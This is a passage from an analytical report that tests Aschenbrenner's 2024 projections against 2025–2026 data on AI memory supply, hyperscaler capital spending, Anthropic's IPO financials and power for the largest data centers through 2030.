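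High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been much harder to supply. The HBM market nearly doubled in value in 2025, but demand grew faster because more chips were sold and each held more memory. A B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 (288 gigabytes against 80) and 2.5 times the computing power. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

American designers met part of that demand by taking supply from other buyers. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM until the United States restricted exports to them in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, as buyers stocked up before the rules took effect. After that, the four designers' share of the world's HBM rose to 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth. With so little left to take from other buyers, their supply could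 grow only about as fast as the memory makers' output from 2026 on.

The memory shortage shows in component costs. Memory rose from 52 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The same companies also make memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices in those industries too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in their 25 years in the business.

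By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027, and the IEA also expects this.

Nvidia responded to the shortage in 2026 by raising its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia expects to take delivery of $69 billion worth by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later.

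Nvidia's $203 billion in commitments is nearly four times what all four designers spent on chip components in 2025, although it covers a wider range of parts. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that demand still exceeded supply and that the company could pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. Nvidia is also absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted. It expects those costs to cut its gross margin from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the current quarter.

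### Whether chips or power were scarcer

Aschenbrenner expected buyers to wait about a year for chips and much longer for power, land, permits and buildings. He wrote in 2024 that power had already become the binding constraint for 1 GW clusters.

There is little sign that owners had chips they could not switch on in 2025 and 2026, as they would have if power had been a tighter limit than chip supply. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, but by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Nvidia reported that its hyperscale customers had Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation had taken.

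These reports come from companies with an interest in appearing fast, and a developer without power would probably not order chips at all. Nvidia, however, had more orders than it could fill, whereas a lack of power would then have led to weak orders and unsold stock. It did hold one large stock, about 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, but was reportedly waiting for permission to ship them to China.

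Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. This doesn't prove that chips were scarce, because a shortage of data centers with enough electricity to run them would also raise rents. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to secure more computing power.

For the industry as a whole, chips were therefore probably the tighter limit in 2026. Aschenbrenner was right that memory and packaging, rather than silicon, would limit production in the near term. But he expected memory to be easy to expand, and it has been short for well over a year, in a shortage that is not expected to ease before 2028. His argument that chips would be the smaller constraint relied mainly on TSMC's spare silicon, which is of no use without memory.

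His claim is stronger for the single largest cluster. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 equal 4 to 7 percent of a year's shipments, so a developer with enough money can get the chips by outbidding others. Power is harder to secure this way because it depends on what the local grid and available turbines can deliver to the site. A general memory shortage reduces the supply of chips for everyone, but it need not stop the richest buyer from building the largest cluster.

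## Capital: spending, revenue and borrowing compared with the projections

Memory and turbine makers sold out in 2026 because AI companies and their suppliers could outbid other customers. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that AI revenue would fund such purchases, or at least persuade investors and lenders to fund them.

### The revenue loop

According to Situational Awareness, GPT-4's $500 million training cluster had paid for itself because Microsoft and OpenAI were soon earning billions of dollars a year from AI. A 2024 cluster costing billions would also pay off if their AI revenue continued toward a run rate of more than $10 billion. As long as each round of chips earned enough, companies would pay for another round ten times larger.

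AI investment takes a long time to pay off because a developer has to order chips, build the data center, train the model and find customers, and it must order the next round of chips before it has recovered the money spent on the last. Aschenbrenner therefore called the boom "investment-led" and expected spending to outpace revenue. He was unsure how quickly customers would adopt the products. A company might have to rework its procedures to get much out of a chatbot, and he thought this could hold back revenue until AI models could work more like new colleagues.

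He expected the loop to speed up once a large technology company reached a revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI. AI would then be the largest source of revenue at America's biggest companies, and their share prices would rise. The first company worth $10 trillion might soon follow, along with the first corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions of dollars. He also argued that white-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that did even a fraction of their work could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

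### Investment in 2024 and 2026

The best public record of the spending is the capex that the four hyperscalers report each quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their total for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier. That was also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent in the third quarter |
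|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October total. Microsoft had forecast $175 billion in July but cut the figure because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft had also expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve.

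Aschenbrenner's $500 billion projection for 2026 covered only AI spending, but by every builder in the world. To compare it with the hyperscalers' total spending, we have to subtract their non-AI spending and add other builders' AI spending.

Amazon's warehouses and delivery network are the easiest spending to subtract. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter capex, or 65 percent. If that share holds for the full year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion is for other things, which leaves roughly $640 billion to $660 billion for the four companies. Some of that pays for ordinary cloud computing. A much stricter test is to assume that none of the $250 billion spent in 2024 was for AI, and that the companies spent the same amount on other things in 2026. That would leave $470 billion to $490 billion for AI, which is certainly too low because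 AI was already driving much of the spending in 2024.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what the other builders spend. Those builders bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia products in the October quarter, which would go into data centers costing about $69 billion in all at Epoch AI's usual split between equipment and buildings. Their purchases had grown quickly during the year, so the total for 2026 is less than four times that, perhaps $200 billion to $250 billion. Some of this spending is counted twice, because hyperscalers rent capacity from smaller cloud companies and include certain long leases in their own capex.

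Worldwide AI investment in 2026 is therefore between $470 billion and $900 billion. Estimated chip shipments give a slightly higher range of $650 billion to $1.1 trillion, based on 21 million to 35 million H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, the cost implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. Aschenbrenner's $500 billion was probably too low, but it is within a factor of two of most of these estimates, so the 2026 step is *met*.

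The 2024 step of $150 billion is also *met*. The margin is $75 billion to $300 billion, and the four companies' AI spending would fall within it if it was at least 30 percent of their total spending.

### The trillion dollars due in 2027

None of the four has published a capex figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year.

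The companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts imply $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter. At that pace, they would spend $820 billion to $900 billion in 2027. Reaching $1 trillion that year would take only 11 to 22 percent more.

The 2027 step, more than $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, is *not yet due*. If spending simply stayed at its late-2026 pace, the industry would come close, because smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments add to what the four spend. Late deliveries could still hold spending down, as they did at Microsoft.

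### Comparison with earlier building booms

Aschenbrenner expected $1 trillion a year to seem outrageous, so he compared it with earlier investments. One trillion dollars a year would be about 3 percent of American GDP. If GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, the four companies are spending 2.3 percent of it, though some of the money goes to sites and equipment abroad.

| Program | Total | Per year |
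|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo, peak years | | About $100 billion (0.4% of GDP) |
| Telecoms, 1996–2001 | Nearly $1 trillion | About $170 billion |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 40% of GDP, or $11 trillion at today's American scale | About $1.1 trillion (4% of GDP) |
| Four hyperscalers, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion (2.3% of GDP) |

The hyperscalers now spend twice as much in a quarter as Apollo would cost today in its peak year. Their capex for 2024 and 2026 combined, leaving out 2025, is almost as much as the telecoms industry spent in six years. However, the telecoms figure is adjusted only for inflation, and the economy was much smaller in the 1990s, so the telecoms boom was larger as a share of GDP than it appears in the table.

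Of these cases, only the railways were bigger relative to GDP. Britain invested an average of 4 percent of GDP a year in them for a decade, and the four companies are spending a little over half that share in the third year of the boom. To match the railways' share at today's GDP, they would need to spend about $1.1 trillion a year for ten years.

These cases support his point that an economy can invest on this scale, but they also show the risk to investors. British railway shares crashed in the late 1840s, and many telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2001, although the tracks and cables stayed in use.

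### OpenAI's $10 billion run rate

Aschenbrenner's first revenue projection was that OpenAI's revenue run rate would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. He extended the pace at which it had reportedly doubled, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024.

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its revenue had passed $10 billion. Altman then expected it to finish the year at about $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). Revenue had doubled about every seven months since February 2024, rather than every six as projected. OpenAI passed the figure within the projected year, so the step is *met*, a few months late.

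### A technology company with $100 billion of AI revenue

He got the next milestone by "very naively" extending the same doubling, which gives a $100 billion run rate around the middle of 2026. The trend came from OpenAI, a start-up, but he applied it to large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, counting revenue from AI products and from selling access to models.

The large companies' published figures do not match that definition because they cover revenue for whole cloud divisions, including storage, databases and other services as well as AI.

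| Company | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 ($133 billion a year) | Everything sold through the Azure cloud service |
| Alphabet | $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 ($99 billion a year) | Everything sold by Google Cloud |
| OpenAI | About $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 (forecast) | Annualized revenue for the whole company |
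| Anthropic | About $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 | Annualized revenue for the whole company |

Azure's revenue, only part of which comes from AI, passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* includes no total for AI revenue. We can estimate how large AI's share would have to be, starting with Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

To show that $100 billion was plausible, Aschenbrenner imagined a third of Office's 350 million paying subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. By July 2026 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%* (2026). That is about a quarter of the number he imagined. At Copilot's original price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in about $11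 billion a year.

The other $89 billion would have to come from Azure, and AI would need to make up two-thirds of Azure's revenue. Azure's quarterly revenue grew by about $11 billion in a year. Even if all of that growth came from AI, AI would have had to make up half of Azure's revenue the year before, which is unlikely. The total would also include computing rented to AI developers, which he did not count. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted report that no other source confirms, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for the quarter.

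Google's cloud business is growing faster. Its second-quarter revenue rose 82 percent from a year earlier, according to ITWeb's *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue more than doubled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that AI and ordinary cloud services are hard to separate, because customers who spend more on AI also buy more computing and storage. He expects AWS to grow more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028.

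Aschenbrenner was right that AI would become these companies' main source of growth. Azure alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's revenue growth in the year to September 2026, although part of Azure's growth came from services other than AI.

Anthropic, which was not on his list, is the closest match to the $100 billion step. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). It reached about $81 billion by the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to the company's filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026). Doubling every six months from $10 billion at the start of 2025 would give $80 billion in July 2026, so Anthropic was about four months behind his trend.

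The step is *partly met*. No large technology company has reported $100 billion a year from AI, but Anthropic has reached four-fifths of that. If it grows for another two months as it did in October, Anthropic would pass $100 billion around the end of the year.

### What Anthropic's filing shows about AI revenue

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results on November 2. It is the first developer of leading AI models outside the technology giants to publish its accounts in this way, so its figures are the best available evidence on the revenue loop.

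A run rate can overstate how secure a company's revenue is. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is $68 billion a year, close to the late-September run rate of $71 billion. But customers can stop paying at any time. In the first half of the year, 83 percent of revenue came from usage rather than subscriptions (The Irish Times, 2026, *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers*). Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

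Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

Accounting methods make revenue comparisons harder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their own customers. A developer can record as revenue the full price the customer pays, or only what is left after the reseller takes its share. Futurum Group noted that Anthropic records the full price, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that leave out the reseller's share. The three companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, so their cloud revenue includes some of the money that Anthropic's customers pay. Adding up the revenue of cloud companies and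 AI developers therefore counts some of it twice.

Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The Irish Times cited a calculation by the former analyst Henry Blodget that monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. Growth rose to about 14 percent in October. Lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

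### Whether revenue pays for the next round

The loop has worked for Anthropic so far. Its computing costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved for years, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay, it would have had a profit margin of 15 percent, compared with 19 percent the quarter before.

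Anthropic is relying on rising revenue to pay for its contracts. It listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. If computing stayed at 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $190 billion a year on average, more than twice its October run rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand for its products is near saturation. Anthropic can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice, but many require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

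The developers' revenue has grown more than Aschenbrenner's argument required. Early in 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion, and Anthropic's revenue for that whole year was less than $400 million. By the autumn of 2026, their combined annualized revenue was at least $100 billion, even if OpenAI's had not grown since the end of 2025. Their revenue therefore grew more than fortyfold, while annual AI investment grew perhaps three to sixfold. Aschenbrenner had expected spending to rise faster than revenue, but revenue rose faster in proportional terms. In dollars, however, the gap between them widened from roughly $150 billion to several hundred billion.

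Most of that gap falls on the cloud companies because they own most of the chips. Alphabet said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending and last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If all four hyperscalers split their spending this way, what they buy in 2026 alone will depreciate by $85 billion to $115 billion a year. Their revenue from those purchases would have to cover that, plus electricity and staff, before they made any profit.

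OpenAI and Anthropic do not pay the hyperscalers nearly enough to cover that. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and not all of it went to the hyperscalers. The rest has to come from other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products, where new AI revenue may partly replace old revenue. Google's search revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter, when analysts had expected 15 percent, and some investors fear that AI is taking over its business, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

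### Cash flow and bonds

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they had to spend savings or raise money. Over the full twelve months, Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

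The total could be negative by the end of the year. The capex forecasts imply that the four will spend $70 billion to $110 billion more in the last quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Their operations would have to bring in $10 billion to $50 billion more than in that earlier quarter to cover the year's spending.

The largest cloud companies have increasingly turned to borrowing. Reuters reported in late November that they would issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That total covers many sales by several companies, so none of them can be the single sale of many hundreds of billions that Aschenbrenner predicted. He expected that sale after a technology company first reached $100 billion of AI revenue, which hasn't happened, so the prediction is *not yet due*.

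There are also no reports of any company reaching a value of $10 trillion. Alphabet was worth about $3.9 trillion before its third-quarter results, judging by its loss of almost 13 percent, or about $500 billion, the day after. Anthropic was expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

Share sales have raised more money than his essay suggested. SpaceX raised $86 billion in June 2026, the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November to raise about $68.5 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of its stock.

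Anthropic raised this money to cover what it has promised to buy, not because it was short of cash. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $132 billion, including short-term investments. Its bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt traded at about 8.5 percent, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Commitments off the balance sheet

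Much of the financing doesn't appear as debt. A company that signs a 15-year lease on an unfinished data center, or commits to buying chips over several years, usually does not list the obligation on its balance sheet until the lease starts or the chips arrive. The rating agency Moody's put these commitments at $2.8 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, The Irish Times reported. That is nearly four times the 2026 capex of the four companies.

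Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. Anthropic has about $8 billion of debt on its balance sheet and about $865 billion of off-balance-sheet computing commitments, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), which cites a report by the investment firm Inviu.

Meta's data center projects in Louisiana and Texas are an example of this. They should cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest 20 percent, or about $8 billion. Other investors own the remaining 80 percent, so most of the $41 billion never appears in Meta's capex. Meta will instead pay to lease the buildings for years, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

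Capex figures therefore understate AI investment. The arrangement also shifts risk to lenders and outside owners, who depend on one tenant continuing to need the building.

Some of the money that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic comes back to them as revenue. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In return, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google. Anthropic's backers also record a gain when its value rises. Microsoft booked $3.2 billion on its stake in the quarter that ended in June.

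Because of these arrangements, a fall in demand for AI would affect several companies at once. Google would lose a customer for its computing power and part of the value of its investment, while still owing money to its suppliers. The arrangements may still be sound, since Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter from its own customers.

According to Reuters, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report and warned that trouble in one part of the system could spread more easily to others. The Bank also judged that share prices still looked stretched on some measures after the autumn's falls.

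### Investors' doubts and the companies' replies

Investors began to worry before the Bank published its warning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reported that share prices fell sharply in October as investors questioned whether the trillions going into data centers would earn enough soon enough, and that bond yields rose. In early November, after Democrats made gains in the midterm elections and investors began to expect stricter regulation, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent in a week. Higher interest rates are the most direct threat to the smaller developers and cloud companies, which may not be able to afford the debt their projects need.

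The skeptics' case is mainly about timing. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while the contracts run for a decade or longer. Revenue depends on customers who can leave within a month. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had launched in the previous six months, according to the Inviu report. A developer that stops training new models could therefore lose its customers quickly, so it cannot pause its spending to let revenue catch up.

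The companies answer that they cannot build fast enough to meet existing demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed contracts for future sales at the end of September, 73 percent more than a year earlier but slightly less than in June. Much of this backlog comes from AI developers, so it is good evidence of demand only if they can pay. OpenAI alone agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services.

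Jassy described AI as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He acknowledged that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but told investors, "We can fund this plan." Meta conceded that its Muse models are expensive to run. It expects them to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and highly profitable if efficiency keeps improving for several years.

Anthropic gave a similar answer to worries about a price war. Its latest model completes tasks 40 percent more cheaply than the one before, and the company pointed to its revenue growth after an earlier price cut in November 2025. Investors seem to have accepted this, ordering about $500 billion of its shares, roughly eight times the amount for sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). But its expected value had fallen from as much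 as $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a few weeks.

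## From one gigawatt to a hundred: the steps due by 2028 and 2030

The bonds and share sales of 2026 are paying for data centers that will open in 2027 and 2028. Aschenbrenner projected a 2028 cluster with 10 million H100-equivalents that would draw 10 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest sites due that year would have about half of that computing capacity and a quarter of that power.

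### The largest sites due by 2028

The table below lists the four sites that Epoch AI projected would have the most IT power in November 2026. The chip figures are also Epoch AI's estimates. Most are for 2030 and come from Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, while the New Carlisle figure dates from June. Costs assume Epoch AI's usual $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

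| Site | User | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 4.5 million | $86 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 1.7 million | $73 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2.2 GW | 5.1 million | $67 billion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW | 4.1 million | $62 billion |
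| Aschenbrenner's 2028 step | | | 10 GW | 10 million | Hundreds of billions |

Two more sites have enough chips to belong in this group. Kiplinger lists Stargate Shackelford in Texas at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, at 3.7 million. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have about 5 million H100-equivalents on completion. In June 2026, it expected 3.7 million by January 2028.

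A cluster counts toward the step closest to it in ratio, so about 3 million H100-equivalents or 3 GW would be enough for the 2028 step. Five of the six sites would pass 3 million H100-equivalents, but none would pass 3 GW, and even Fairwater would cost slightly less than $100 billion. The step is *not yet due*, but current plans suggest it will be *partly met*.

The Texas and New Mexico sites should be complete only in late 2028, which leaves little room for delay. In June, Epoch AI expected the first part of QTS Cedar Rapids, with almost a million H100-equivalents, to open by mid-November 2026, but the site was not among the five largest at the end of that month.

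Power falls further short of Aschenbrenner's projections than computing does because he held power at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, while new chips need much less. Fairwater would need about 0.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Stargate New Mexico about 0.43. At those rates, his 10 million H100-equivalents would draw 4 to 6 GW, about half the power he projected. New Carlisle would need more, about 1.4 kilowatts, because the June estimate assumes Amazon's less efficient chips.

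Only two American campuses have plans for close to 10 GW, and neither will be that large in 2028. OpenAI's Pike County site in Ohio should have 0.8 GW of IT power that year and 8 GW in 2032. In Utah, the backers of the Stratos project want 9 GW, more electricity than the whole state uses, but lawsuits and local opposition have held up construction, according to Kiplinger. The project's first stage would draw 1.5 GW.

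### Extending the recent pace

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continued, the largest site would reach 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2028, about 18 million by the end of that year and about 190 million by the end of 2030. Aschenbrenner's figures for those years are 10 million and 100 million, so the recent pace would be enough to reach both. But the largest site in known plans for 2028 would have less than a third of the capacity the trend gives.

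Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the projected computing capacity. Epoch AI tested its trend by randomly varying the size and opening date of each site 1,000 times, and got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Those rates give between 8 million and 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028.

The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months. If that continued, its IT power would reach about 7 GW at the end of 2028 and 37 GW at the end of 2030. Even then, with cooling included, the site would have about half of the 100 GW that Aschenbrenner gave for 2030.

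| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's steps | 10 million, 10 GW | 100 million, 100 GW |
| Recent record growth, extended | 18 million, 7 GW (IT) | 190 million, 37 GW (IT) |
| Pilz and colleagues (June of each year) | 3 million, 2 GW | 20 million, 9 GW |
| Largest known plans | 5.1 million, 2.3 GW (IT) | About 4.4 GW (IT) if Pike County grows steadily |

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring the size of the largest site back toward the trend. After reviewing every known data center that could become the largest, it concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028.

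Plans for 2030 are less complete, because a company that wants a site by then may not have bought the land yet. If the Pike County site grows at a steady rate between 2028 and 2032, it would have about 4.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2030. With chips like those expected in New Mexico, it could run about 13 million H100-equivalents, which would meet the 2028 step two years late.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030

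In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in 2030 by comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including networking and cooling.

The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation but not 5,000 times as much power, for three reasons:

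- Chips were doing about 1.28 times as much computing per watt each year, which comes to a factor of 4 by 2030.
- Developers would move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does twice as many operations a second.
- Training runs were getting 20 percent longer each year. By 2030 they would be 3 times as long, so Llama's 72 days would become more than 200.

Multiplying the three gives 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is close to 6 GW.

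The study then asked how large a run each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | What would be available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked sites in the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
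| Latency | Batches of about 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest constraint. For a training run spread across linked sites, the researchers assumed that American data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. If the company with the largest share held a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run, the run would have about 8 GW.

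The 30 GW figure now looks too low. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI considered more than 50 GW of American AI capacity plausible by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites worldwide whose combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and would reach about 50 GW once completed.

The estimate for chips has held up better. In the study's middle case, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and is on course for about 200 million by the end of 2028. A cluster of 10 million would use 5 percent of the 2028 stock, so chip supply alone need not prevent one.

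Whether there will be enough data is harder to judge. Developers train models on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion, and that images and video could add nearly as much. It left out text that AI models write for other models, since the research on it was new. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, is more pessimistic. It argues that the many newer models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need several times more text to train efficiently. It estimates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for 2030, would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers would have to repeat the same text many times, with diminishing benefit.

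Latency limits training because a model must process one batch of data and update its weights before it starts the next. Bigger models take longer over each batch because signals pass through more layers and between more chips. Larger batches help only up to a point. Epoch AI did not expect this limit to matter before 2030.

### The 2025 estimates and the gap to 100 GW

Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading system of June 2030 would use 2 million chips, need 9 GW of power, and require $200 billion of hardware plus another $90 billion for the building and power equipment. They thought the chips and the money were attainable and that power would be the main obstacle.

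So far their extrapolation has been too low. They projected 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 MW for June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had passed both figures by March and that Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents around mid-year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also projected clusters costing about $200 billion. It forecast that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025, and that large jobs would run across several sites to reduce the demand on any one grid.

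Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Their method resembles that of 2024, but they expected training times to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because many runs already lasted more than 100 days and developers want to try new ideas quickly. Shorter runs need more chips at once and therefore more power. The researchers did not check whether utilities could supply the upper end of the power forecast.

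All these estimates are far below Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, although he and Epoch AI expected nearly the same growth in computation. Both projected a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, Epoch AI in the size of the training run and Aschenbrenner in the size of the cluster. His power figure is higher because he assumed 100 million H100-equivalents drawing 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's run needs about 20 million, because it lasts longer and uses simpler arithmetic, and each draws about 0.3 kilowatts, for a total of about 6 GW.

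Epoch AI and EPRI considered it plausible that all the world's AI data centers together would have more than 100 GW of capacity in 2030. A single 100 GW cluster would take nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for other developers or for serving customers.

### What $1 trillion would buy

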